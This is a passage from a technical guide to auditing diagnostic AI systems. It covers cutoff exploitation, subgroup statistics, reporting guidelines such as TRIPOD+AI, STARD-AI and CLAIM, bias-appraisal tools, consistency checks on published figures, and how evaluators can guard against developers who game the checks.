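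The largest gap in the results, 0.328, came from a model that predicts heart disease from a 2024 US health survey. Two of the racial groups had only about 14 and 26 people in the test set. If heart disease was as common in those groups as among all respondents (7.5%), they would contain about one and two ill people. With one ill person among 14, the AUC is the share of the 13 healthy people who scored lower than that person. Without the two groups, the gap was 0.221, still more than four times the limit. The smaller figure is fairer because RISED's own rules exclude groups of fewer than 30 from the verdict.

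Comparing the best group with the worst exaggerates differences even when the groups are larger. Suppose ten separate groups each have 400 patients, 40 of them ill, and System A's true AUC is 0.856 in every group. Each measured AUC would have a standard error of about 0.03, and the highest and lowest would differ by about 0.09 on average. The measured gap would usually exceed the 0.05 limit even though the true gap is zero, although the result might be inconclusive under RISED because the verdict depends on the whole interval.

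The chest X-ray study has a similar weakness in its result for patients over 80 in ChestX-ray14. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues caution that the test set had only 37 images from these patients with the "no finding" label, but the miss rate depends on the images that show disease. If patients over 80 accounted for 1% of the test images, as they did in the whole collection, only about 27 of their images showed disease. A miss rate near 30% would then have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

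Small groups can hide a real gap or create a false one. If System A finds six of ten ill patients in a group, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 26% to 88%. That interval includes the first group's 77.3%, but this doesn't show that the system works equally well for both groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 77.3% and 59.9%, an evaluator needs about 110 ill patients in each group. At 10% prevalence, that means about 1,100 patients per group, or 2,200 in all. Leaving small groups out of the report would hide the problem, so it is better to print their counts and wide intervals.

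Testing many groups makes chance findings likely. With 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level, at least one would appear significant 64% of the time even if no gap existed. RISED limits this risk across its eight main tests with the Holm–Bonferroni method, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. This stricter standard requires more patients. At the threshold for the smallest of 20 p-values, the evaluator would need about 200 ill patients per group instead of 110.

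No such correction works if the developer chose the groups after seeing the results. Barocas, Krones and colleagues point out in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021) that the design of a subgroup evaluation influences its results and conclusions. For example, about 34% of the images in the combined chest X-ray collection came from patients aged 60 to 80, and 9% from patients over 80. If sensitivity were 77% in the younger group and 60% in the older, a developer could merge them into "over 60" and report about 74%, which would shrink a 17-point gap to three or four points.

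A critic can do the reverse by trying different age bands until one shows a gap. The evaluator should therefore fix the groups and their boundaries at the same time as the cutoff. Gaps found later in other groups are still worth reporting, but they need to be confirmed on new patients before anyone changes a cutoff because of them.

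## What TRIPOD+AI, STARD-AI and CLAIM require

Most of the checks described so far depend on information that only the developer holds, such as each patient's score or the date the cutoff was fixed. Reporting guidelines, which are checklists of what a paper should contain, lead to some of this information being published. A diagnostic AI paper can follow TRIPOD+AI, STARD-AI and CLAIM and still omit what an evaluator needs to compare ROC curves, shift the cutoff or look for clustered scores.

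### Which guideline applies

TRIPOD+AI covers studies that develop or evaluate prediction models, which estimate the probability that a patient has a condition or will develop it. A study of ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, would be a typical case. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items, divided into 52 parts, and marks each part as applying to development, evaluation or both. Collins and colleagues did not consider large language models when they developed the guideline, though they think many of its principles apply to such models.

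CLAIM covers AI in medical imaging, including uses other than diagnosis. *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, by Tejani, Klontzas, Gatti and colleagues (2024), updates the 2020 original and has 44 items. The update followed two rounds of surveys that 72 panel members completed.

STARD-AI covers studies that measure how accurately an AI system diagnoses a condition, judged against a reference standard such as a biopsy. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues published it in September 2025 as *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, after a consensus process with more than 240 people. It adds 18 new or modified items to the 2015 STARD checklist. Fourteen are new and four are revisions, according to *AUDIT-AI*, a protocol for testing commercial detectors of AI-written text.

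A study of how well a model detects pneumonia on chest X-rays would fall under STARD-AI and CLAIM, and under TRIPOD+AI if the model gives a probability. Authors who follow only one of these guidelines may have to disclose much less about the cutoff than those who follow another.

### Where the cutoff came from

Item 15c of STARD-AI requires authors to define the cutoff, give a reason for it and state whether it was prespecified or exploratory. The wording in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* matches item 12a in the EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles* (2015), so the AI version added nothing on this point. The AUDIT-AI team meets item 15c by naming cutoffs of 25%, 50% and 75% in its analysis plan.

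Item 15c doesn't require authors to name the data used to set the cutoff, so "we prespecified the Youden index" would comply. Authors also give a registration number and the location of the full protocol (items 36 and 37). These may provide the dated evidence an evaluator needs, if the protocol states the cutoff.

TRIPOD+AI is more specific about the cutoff's origin. Item 15 requires authors to explain "how the thresholds were identified", but it applies only to studies that develop a model. Suppose a hospital tests a commercial system, finds too many false alarms at the developer's cutoff, picks a better one using the same test patients and publishes the result. Item 15 doesn't apply because the hospital hasn't developed a model. A careful author would report the new cutoff under item 12f, which covers changes to the model after an evaluation and gives recalibration as the example. However,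 an author could argue that item 12f doesn't apply either, because the model hasn't changed.

Abstracts can reveal even less. TRIPOD+AI has a separate 13-item list for them, which requires performance measures and estimates with confidence intervals but not the cutoff. System B's developer could report "91% accuracy" with a narrow interval in an abstract and comply fully without stating the cutoff.

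CLAIM has no item on how authors chose the cutoff. The only thresholds it mentions are those applied to the data during preprocessing. Item 25 requires authors to describe their search for hyperparameters (settings that control how a model learns), and some might include the cutoff there, but they don't have to. Item 26 does require authors to describe the method and metrics they used to select the final model, so a team that trained ten versions and kept the one with the best accuracy at a cutoff of 0.5 would have to disclose that.

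Machine-learning researchers often use "validation data" for the patients on whom they tune a model, while medical researchers often use it for the patients on whom they test one. "We chose the cutoff on the validation set" could therefore describe either a cutoff locked before testing or one fitted to the test results. Collins and colleagues write "evaluation data" to avoid this problem, and Tejani and colleagues recommend "tuning", "internal testing" and "external testing". An evaluator who sees "validation data" should ask whether the published sensitivity and specificity come from the same patients used to choose the cutoff.

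The table matches the checks with the closest items in each guideline.

| Check | TRIPOD+AI | STARD-AI | CLAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare whole curves | 12e and 23a: name the plots used; plots of results optional | 30: only if authors give the distribution of scores | 38: ROC analysis as one example of a method |
| Trace the cutoff | 15: how authors identified it (development studies only) | 15c: definition, reason, prespecified or exploratory | None |
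| Shift the cutoff | None | 21: only if authors did such an analysis | 30: robustness, with no mention of the cutoff |
| Look for clustered scores | None | 30: only if authors give the distribution of scores | None |
| Check prevalence and patient mix | 13: class imbalance; 20c: comparison with development data (evaluation studies only) | 26a: severity; 28: match with the intended population | 7: fit with the target population; 38: class imbalance |
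| Compare subgroups | 14: fairness methods; 23a: subgroup results | 21: variability in accuracy; 23: error and fairness analysis, "if undertaken" | 37: subgroup results; 39: failure analysis |
| Test at another site | 16: differences between development and evaluation data | 29: how the outside data differ | 33: external testing, or a reason for its absence |
| Judge the role of chance | 23a: confidence intervals | 31: precision of estimates | 29 and 38: measures of uncertainty |
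| Obtain the scores | 18e: availability of data | 40a: data and code; 40b: stored outputs | 43: software, model or data |

### Curves, shifted cutoffs and score distributions

None of the three guidelines requires a full ROC curve, a precision-recall curve, results at neighbouring cutoffs or a histogram of scores. TRIPOD+AI calls for authors to name the plots they used and to "consider plots" when they present results. CLAIM's item 38 lists ROC analysis and calibration curves as examples of appropriate methods. A cutoff sweep would fit under CLAIM's item on robustness to "various assumptions or initial conditions", but so would retraining the model from different random starting points.

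STARD-AI's item 30 could supply most of what is missing, depending on how authors meet it. It requires a cross-tabulation of the system's results, "or their distribution", against the reference standard. Most readers will take this to mean a table of four counts, which can't show whether Systems A and B share an ROC curve.

The developers could instead publish the distribution of scores among ill and healthy patients. For Systems A and B it would be identical.

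| Patients | Below 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.75 to 1.25 | 1.25 to 2.0 | 2.0 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill (1,000) | 106 | 121 | 174 | 290 | 309 |
| Healthy (9,000) | 5,388 | 1,572 | 1,089 | 746 | 205 |

Adding the columns from 0.75 up gives System A's results, and the last column alone gives System B's. The table also gives two other operating points, 0.25 and 1.25, and shows that moving the cutoff from 0.75 to 1.25 would miss 174 more ill patients. It takes little more space than the four counts. Checking for clustered scores would require narrower bins.

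Item 40b of STARD-AI could be even more useful. Under it, authors state whether they have stored the system's outputs in a form that others can audit and evaluate. An evaluator who obtains the unrounded scores, diagnoses and patient characteristics can recalculate almost everything. But authors can comply by answering "no", and some may not answer at all. The completed STARD-AI checklist from a study that used acoustic features cites a paragraph on the cutoff but has blank entries for sample size, fairness analysis, registration, protocol and stored outputs. The paper may still contain some of this information, but the checklist doesn't show where.

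Some items make an exploited figure harder to present without prohibiting it. TRIPOD+AI requires authors to explain why they chose their performance measures (item 12e), and CLAIM requires them to explain how those measures address what matters most clinically (item 28). System B's developer would have to defend accuracy as the headline measure for a system that misses 691 of 1,000 ill patients. CLAIM also calls for a table of predicted against actual categories (item 39), which would show those 691 missed patients.

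### Prevalence and subgroups

STARD-AI has the most useful items on patient mix. Under item 28, authors state whether the distribution of the condition in their data matches that among the intended patients. A developer who tested System B on 500 ill and 500 healthy people would have to report that the mix in a screening clinic is different, but wouldn't have to recalculate precision for that clinic. Authors also report how severe the disease was among ill patients (item 26a) and which other conditions the remaining patients had (item 26b). Both items date from the 2015 checklist. A reader who compared this information with the same information for an earlier test set would see if someone had removed the mild cases.

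TRIPOD+AI's item 13 covers studies that adjust for class imbalance. Fridman and Goldstein trained their HER2 models on batches that were half positive, so they would have to explain why and describe any later recalibration. They raised the cutoff instead of recalibrating the scores, and item 13 as worded doesn't quite cover raising a cutoff. Item 15 covers the choice of cutoff, and it applies here because they developed the models.

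TRIPOD+AI is firmer than STARD-AI on subgroups. It requires performance to be reported with confidence intervals, "including for any key subgroups". STARD-AI's item 23 requires a description of error analyses and assessments of bias and fairness only "if undertaken", so a team that did none has nothing to report. The AUDIT-AI protocol paraphrases this item without the qualification, which makes it look compulsory. Sounderajah and colleagues, who developed STARD-AI, write that authors are "encouraged" to cover bias and fairness.

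Even the firmer TRIPOD+AI item doesn't specify which measure to report. A paper could comply by reporting only the AUC for each subgroup, but two subgroups can have the same AUC even when the system misses far more disease in one. An evaluator should therefore ask for the four counts in each subgroup at the locked cutoff, whichever guideline the authors followed.

One advantage of STARD-AI is that item 21 requires authors to separate prespecified analyses of variability from exploratory ones, which helps readers spot age bands chosen after seeing the results. CLAIM item 38 instead requires authors to identify the subpopulations in which the model worked best and worst, a comparison readers can judge only if they have each group's size and confidence interval.

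### How often authors comply

Published papers often omit information that the guidelines already require. *Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (2025) pools reviews that checked papers against the 2020 version of CLAIM. Among 421 individual studies, the median paper reported 68% of applicable items.

Eleven items were missing from at least half of the papers to which they applied. Several of them matter for detecting cutoff exploitation:

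- statistical measures of significance and uncertainty
- estimates of diagnostic accuracy with their precision
- analysis of incorrectly classified cases
- demographic and clinical characteristics of the patients in each part of the data
- registration number
- access to the full protocol

A reader of such a paper may be unable to tell whether a gain exceeds chance, or to find dated evidence of the cutoff.

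The 68% may be too high, because the review team counted partly reported items as reported. On the other hand, it covers papers from as far back as 1997, long before CLAIM came out in 2020. Compliance was higher in papers published after the checklist, but it did not improve further from year to year. The underlying judgements also vary in quality, and of 28 reviews in which several people assessed the papers, only three measured how reliable the ratings were.

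A high CLAIM compliance score doesn't mean that a study tested its system well. *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis* reviews studies of AI that detects disease around dental implants. Their compliance averaged 73%, and the best reached 82.5%, yet none was registered, made a protocol accessible or tested its system on external data. The score gives a missing external test the same weight as any other missing item. Tejani and colleagues point out that CLAIM was not designed as a scoring system.

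No CLAIM item covers the source of the cutoff, so CLAIM scores also don't measure how often papers disclose it. As a rough guide, the timing of the cutoff was unclear in three of the 16 studies in the neuroimaging review by Agarwal and colleagues. Those 16 had passed strict entry criteria, so the share with unclear timing is probably higher in the wider literature.

### From disclosure to a judgement of bias

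A paper can comply with a guideline by openly describing a bad method. A paper that states "we chose the cutoff that maximised the Youden index on the test set" has reported its choice of cutoff properly, but the sensitivity is still likely to be inflated. The AUDIT-AI team answers the item on how developers built and tested the AI by recording that the vendors don't disclose this, which is honest but leaves the reader no better informed about the products. Collins and colleagues and the EQUATOR Network both warn against using their checklists to appraise a study's quality.

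Reviewers use separate tools to judge bias. The latest for diagnostic accuracy studies is QUADAS-3, published in February 2026 by researchers at the University of Bristol and elsewhere. Reviewers first describe an ideal trial for their question, then judge each result in four areas: participants, the test being studied, the target condition and the analysis. *QUADAS-3 Explanation and Elaboration* (Davenport, Rutjes and colleagues, 2026) gives guidance on each step. For System B as a screening test, the ideal trial might enrol consecutive screening patients, apply a locked cutoff and give everyone the same confirmatory test. A study that biopsied only patients with positive results would fall short of this ideal.

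*QUADAS-3* explains that reviewers now rate each accuracy estimate separately, whereas under QUADAS-2, the previous version, they rated the study as a whole. This is the most important change for cutoffs, and it suits papers that publish several. For example, Fang and colleagues fixed a cutoff of 0.5 for their prostate model in advance, but 0.4 had a higher Youden index on the internal images. A reviewer could accept the result at 0.5 as prespecified and mark down the result at 0.4 if somebody had picked it from the table as the best. With a single rating for the whole study, the reviewer would have to either excuse the selected figure or penalise Fang and colleagues for publishing more results.

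Under the new structure, reviewers can still record a cutoff as prespecified when the paper merely states it, the error that Arredondo Montero found with QUADAS-2. This error should be less common with papers that follow item 15c of STARD-AI, which requires authors to say whether they prespecified the cutoff.

PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, does a similar job for prediction models. It has 16 questions about how well developers built a model and 18 about bias in the evaluation of its performance. None of the 34 mentions a cutoff, but several can expose cutoff exploitation if the reviewer treats choosing the cutoff as part of developing the model:

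- Did the authors avoid relying only on apparent performance, meaning results on the data that produced the model? If they chose the cutoff on the test patients, sensitivity and specificity are partly apparent performance, even though the model never trained on those patients.
- Did they avoid data leakage between the training and test sets? Diagnoses from the test set have leaked into the cutoff in the same example.
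- If they used resampling, did they repeat every development step in each round? A bootstrap that keeps the published cutoff fails this question.
- Did they evaluate performance appropriately, for example with calibration, discrimination and net benefit? System B's accuracy figure would not be enough.

A reviewer who thinks of development only as training could answer "yes" to the first two questions and miss the problem, so PROBAST+AI would be safer with an explicit question about the cutoff. For models trained on artificially balanced data, PROBAST+AI has separate questions on whether developers recalibrated the scores afterwards and whether they evaluated the model on data without the artificial balance. Fridman and Goldstein's test patients kept their natural mix, so the evaluation passes. The scores remained too high for that mix, which counts against the development.

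Reviewers answer "no information" when a paper doesn't report enough to judge, and can rate the risk of bias as unclear. An unclear rating is reasonable when the source of a cutoff is missing, but it shouldn't reassure a hospital about to buy the product. The hospital can ask the developer for the missing date and data, which a reviewer working only from published papers may never get. A single "no" doesn't force a high-risk rating in PROBAST+AI, so two reviewers with the same facts can give different ratings, and their written reasons are more informative than the ratings themselves.

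### What the US regulator expects

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many diagnostic AI products before they go on sale, and it can request evidence that journals don't. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software recommends that developers explain how they determined operating points and report performance, with confidence intervals, in relevant subgroups. FDA guidance doesn't bind developers, even when final, and anyone relying on the draft should check whether the agency has since finalised or changed it. Collins and colleagues propose that regulators' clinical reviewers use TRIPOD+AI to check whether a submission is complete. Much of a submission usually stays confidential, so a hospital should ask the developer for the parts that cover the cutoff and the subgroup results.

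## Checking a published claim and reading the checks together

An evaluator can test part of a published claim before the developer hands over any data. Sensitivity, specificity, precision and accuracy all come from the same four counts, so they must be consistent with one another and with the number of patients in the study.

### Rebuilding the four counts

Many papers omit the counts. *Reporting of test comparisons in diagnostic accuracy studies* reviewed 100 studies that compared tests and found that only 35 gave the counts for at least one test, and 96 gave no measure of how much the tests differed in accuracy. The evaluator can usually reconstruct the counts by multiplying sensitivity by the number of ill patients and specificity by the number of healthy ones.

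Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a model that predicts sleep disorders in children from a blood sample in *Serum Amino Acid and Fatty Acid Metabolites as Predictors of Sleep Disorders*. They studied 143 children with a disorder and 120 without, and reported a sensitivity of 0.881 and a specificity of 0.867. The only whole numbers that round to these figures are 126 affected children correctly identified (126/143 = 0.881) and 104 unaffected children correctly cleared (104/120 = 0.867). The model therefore missed 17 affected children and raised 16 false alarms.

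These counts give a precision of 126/142, or 88.7%, while the paper reports 87.2%. The share of negative calls that are correct is 104/121, or 86.0%, compared with the reported 87.0%. Both gaps are small, but rounding can't explain them. Some reviewers ignore gaps of this size. *Impact of contacting study authors to obtain additional data for systematic reviews* counted only differences above 0.10, and still found them in 17 studies of tests for liver scarring.

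The evaluator should also compare the model's accuracy with that of giving everyone the most common answer. In the sleep study, 54% of the children had a disorder, so calling every child ill would be right 54% of the time. The model was right 87% of the time, which is far better.

### Recovering the prevalence

A stated precision implies a prevalence. If p is precision, s sensitivity, f the false-positive rate and π prevalence, rearranging Bayes' formula gives

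π/(1 − π) = [p/(1 − p)] × f/s.

Suppose a brochure for System B claims a precision of 93.1%, with a sensitivity of 30.9% and a specificity of 97.7%. The odds that a positive call is correct are about 13.5 to 1, and the likelihood ratio s/f is also about 13.5. The odds of disease before the test were therefore about 1 to 1, which means about half the test patients were ill, whether or not the brochure reports it.

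Accuracy, as a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, must lie between them, and it implies a prevalence too. To recover it, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, use

π = (accuracy − specificity)/(sensitivity − specificity).

Fazekas and Kovács (2023), in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, examined a paper on premature birth that used a public dataset with 38 premature births and 262 others, a prevalence of 13%. The paper reported an accuracy of 0.9447, a sensitivity of 0.9139 and a specificity of 0.9733, which together imply a prevalence of 48%. Its team had used software to generate artificial premature cases, bringing the number of premature cases to 244 out of a new total of 506, which is also 48%. The team appears to have tested the model on artificial cases closely resembling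 ones it had trained on.

The published scores were averages over five test sets, so the formula is only approximate. Fazekas and Kovács therefore tried all 918 ways of distributing the real cases among the five sets, and none could produce the reported scores. The scores were possible when the artificial cases were included. Another team had already reached the same diagnosis by rebuilding the models from 11 papers, which is far more work.

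Rounding limits what the accuracy formula can show. With an accuracy of 0.83, a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, prevalence could be anywhere from 13% to 27%. If those three values are instead 0.90, 0.91 and 0.90, it could be anything. If the paper gives the group sizes, a stricter test is possible, because the number of correct calls in each group must be a whole number. With 50 ill and 150 healthy patients, a sensitivity of 0.84 and a specificity of 0.94 mean 42 and 141 correct calls, so accuracy must be 0.915, and a reported 0.9133 is impossible. *mlscorecheck* (2023) describes free software by Fazekas and Kovács that automates such tests.

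Figures that appear impossible may still be correct. Fazekas and Kovács stress that their method produces no false alarms by chance, but it proves only that either the figures or the evaluator's assumptions about the experiment are wrong. They found that the figures in one highly cited paper on skin lesions were possible once they accounted for an unusual weighted definition of sensitivity. Baygin and colleagues show that correct averages over several test sets can also look inconsistent if the evaluator treats them as results from one set.

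These tests can also reveal when an evaluation includes easy cases that raise its scores. Fazekas and Kovács had earlier checked 100 papers on software that traces blood vessels in photographs of the retina. Some teams counted only the pixels inside the round image. Others included the black border, about 30% of all pixels, which raises accuracy and specificity because it is easy to classify as having no vessels. About 30% of the scores fitted neither method and the rest fitted one or the other, but the papers ranked them all together.

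### A sensitivity that falls with the cutoff

In their text, Zhu and colleagues report a sensitivity of 88.1% at a cutoff of 0.748, 74.6% at 0.70 and 71.0% at 0.60. Lowering the cutoff can't reduce sensitivity on the same patients, so these figures can't all come from one set of scores.

Part of the explanation is that their main results table has a column headed "Optimal Cut-Off", containing 0.748, and another headed "Cut-Off", containing 0.561. The 0.748 is the Youden index, since 0.881 + 0.867 − 1 = 0.748. *A novel nonparametric approach for estimating cut-offs in continuous risk indicators* distinguishes the index from the optimal cutoff, which is the score at which the index peaks.

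Zhu and colleagues' table of single blood markers confirms the mix-up. For glutamic acid, the "optimal" column contains 0.58 and the other column contains 60.94 micromoles per litre. Children without a disorder had a median of about 53, so a cutoff of 0.58 would make practically every child positive. The model's real cutoff was almost certainly 0.561.

Correcting the cutoff doesn't resolve everything. Sensitivity would be 88.1% at 0.561, 71.0% at 0.60 and 74.6% at 0.70, so it would still rise between the last two cutoffs. A separate table in the paper gives results for three cutoffs, including a different result for 0.748.

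| Cutoff | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.748 | 69.6% | 80.1% | 0.825 |
| 0.70 | 74.6% | 86.7% | 0.846 |
| 0.60 | 71.0% | 82.4% | 0.805 |

Lowering the cutoff from 0.748 to 0.70 raises both sensitivity and specificity, and lowering it further to 0.60 reduces both. Neither can happen on a single set of scores. The AUC also shouldn't change with the cutoff.

The rows might come from different groups of children, but they don't match the two groups Zhu and colleagues describe. Their 184 training children and 79 test children have reported AUCs of 0.927 and 0.916, well above any in the table. A specificity of 80.1% is also impossible for any group drawn from the 120 children without a disorder, because with ordinary rounding the smallest group that can produce it is 136, of whom 109 are correctly cleared.

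Averaging across cross-validation folds could produce such a value, and the study used ten folds. But if every row used the same ten models and the same children, sensitivity would have to move in the right direction in each fold, and therefore on average. The rows must therefore differ in their children or models, or contain mistakes.

An evaluator should report which figures are inconsistent and ask Zhu and colleagues for the scores, which they offer on reasonable request. Nothing here points to misconduct. The errors don't make the model look better, and other signs suggest that results from separate analyses were mixed together, such as an AUC for phenylalanine of 0.785 in the text and 0.866 in a table. The model's overall AUC of 0.935 may well be right. The mislabelled cutoff still matters, because a clinic that used the abstract's cutoff of 0.748 would probably miss more children than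 the abstract suggests.

### What a full audit needs

System B's figures would pass all of these arithmetic checks, because they are true. Finding out whether B is a better test requires a file with a row for every case, containing:

- the unrounded score from the old version and from the new one
- the true diagnosis, and how doctors confirmed it
- the hospital and the device
- the patient's age, sex and other relevant groups, and the severity of any disease
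- a code that identifies the patient, so that the evaluator can group repeat images

Using the patient code to score by person instead of by recording can change the result considerably. Baygin and colleagues construct a test with 700 recordings from ten people. The model is right on 85.7% of the recordings, but it gets most recordings right for only seven of the ten people (70%, 95% interval 35% to 93%).

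The evaluator also needs to know each value the cutoff has had, when and why it changed, what data were used, and when the developer first saw the test diagnoses. For the sleep study, a file of 263 scores and diagnoses would probably be enough to answer the question within minutes.

The order of the checks matters because some depend on the results of others:

1. Check the published arithmetic.
2. Write down the specificity to match, the step for shifting the cutoff, the subgroups and the relative harm of each error, before opening the file.
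3. Recalculate the published figures from the file. If they don't match, find out why before going further.
4. Record the results at the locked cutoff.
5. Compare the old and new versions' ROC curves on the same patients.
6. Trace the cutoff's history and try to re-derive it from the data the developer says it came from.
7. Break the results down by severity, subgroup and hospital, and recalculate precision for the intended prevalence.
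8. Shift the cutoff and look for clustered scores.
9. Repeat the locked test on new patients.

The choices in step 2 depend on how doctors will use the system. *TRIAGE* (Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026) organises its evaluation framework around the intended use, such as screening or confirming a diagnosis. Shifting the cutoff and looking for clusters come late because they describe the scores near the cutoff and can't show whether the new version is better.

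### Which checks detect which exploitation

| Check | Cutoff moved along the same curve | Cutoff or results picked after testing | Scores shaped around the cutoff | Flattering patient mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched ROC comparison | Yes | No | Often: little or no gain across the curve | Only if both versions score the same patients |
| History and re-derivation of the cutoff | Shows the move, but not whether the test improved | Yes | No | No |
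| Shifting the cutoff | No | Sometimes, if the result sits on a sharp peak | Sometimes, if the gain vanishes one step away | No |
| Clustering of scores | No | No | Sometimes, but not if every score moved equally | No |
| Results by severity, subgroup and prevalence | No | Only if the developer tuned a cutoff for each group | No | Yes, if the file records what changed |

No single row is enough to judge a system. System B's accuracy stays steady when the cutoff shifts and its scores don't cluster, but it fails the matched ROC comparison.

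A cutoff picked on a few test cases produces the opposite pattern. Suppose the developer of System C tests it on 100 patients, ten of them ill, and publishes the cutoff with the highest Youden index. C really is better than A, so it may well pass the ROC comparison, but the published sensitivity will probably be too high. The evaluator can detect this by re-deriving the cutoff or by testing the published one on new patients.

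If a developer drops the mild cases from A's test set, A's curve can look exactly like C's. The cutoff's history and the scores will also look normal. Without the earlier patients' scores for comparison, only results separated by severity will show that A detects mild disease no better than before.

### A better test with a worse cutoff

Real updates often change the scores and the cutoff together. For example, System A's developer replaced it with System C and raised the cutoff to 2.0, and accuracy rose by 15.6 points. Each change's share of that gain depends slightly on which is applied first. Averaging the two orders attributes about 1.6 points to the better scores and about 14 to the cutoff.

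The same method can divide a change in net benefit between the scores and the cutoff. If a missed patient is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the update lowers net benefit from 0.055 to 0.048, leaving patients slightly worse off. Changing the scores first adds 0.012, and raising the cutoff then subtracts 0.019. In the other order, raising the cutoff subtracts 0.026 and the better scores add 0.019. Averaged over the two orders, the scores add 0.016 and the cutoff subtracts 0.023.

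This is not a reason to reject System C. Among 10,000 patients, of whom 1,000 are ill, C with a cutoff of 1.0 would find 841 of the ill and raise 1,428 false alarms, while A finds 773 and raises 2,040. The evaluator should accept that C is the better test, reject the 15.6 points as a measure of how much better it is, and recommend a lower cutoff. If the evaluator uses these 10,000 patients to choose that cutoff, they should test it on other patients.

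### False alarms in the audit

An honest developer can fail a check by chance. If five independent checks each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, 23% of honest claims will fail at least one. Checks on the same patients aren't fully independent, so the true figure would differ but still be well above 5%.

An audit's positive predictive value depends on prevalence, as a diagnostic test's does. Suppose 100 of 1,000 published claims involve cutoff exploitation, and the checks flag 80 of them. The checks would also flag about 207 (23%) of the 900 claims that don't involve it, so only 28% of the flagged claims would involve cutoff exploitation.

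Fazilati and colleagues recommend correcting for multiple comparisons, and the Holm–Bonferroni method would work here. But a correction makes real exploitation harder to detect, and requiring a claim to fail several checks would be worse, since the table shows that some forms of exploitation cause only one check to fail. A better approach is to name the matched ROC comparison as the main test of whether the system has improved, and to follow up a failure on any other check by looking for another effect that the suspected exploitation should have. For example, if a developer picked the cutoff on the test patients, sensitivity should usually be lower on new patients than the published figure.

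### Developers who know the checks

A developer who knows these checks can prepare for them. Doubling the distance of every System A score from the cutoff halves the flip rate for a 0.1 shift, from 2.9% to 1.5%, without changing any patient's rank or result. Spreading adjusted scores over a wider range can hide a cluster. A developer can also try cutoffs on the test patients in private and then register the best one as "prespecified", so that the recorded history shows nothing wrong. Even the ROC comparison fails if the developer has trained the new version on the test patients.

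All of these except the rescaling are much harder to exploit when the evaluator holds the test data. Fazekas and Kovács mention machine-learning competitions, such as those on Kaggle, where the organisers withhold a test set. For a diagnostic system, it is safer for the evaluator to run the software than to send out the images and wait for scores, because a developer who has the images could ask radiologists to read them.

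The evaluator should also limit the number of attempts. If a version that falls just short of the required standard has a 20% chance of passing by luck, five independent attempts would give it a 67% chance of passing at least once. The real chance is probably lower, because successive versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes on the same patients. But the developer can also use each result to tune the next version to those patients. The evaluator can limit this tuning by reporting only whether the system passed, rather than a full set of scores, and by bringing in new patients for each major version.
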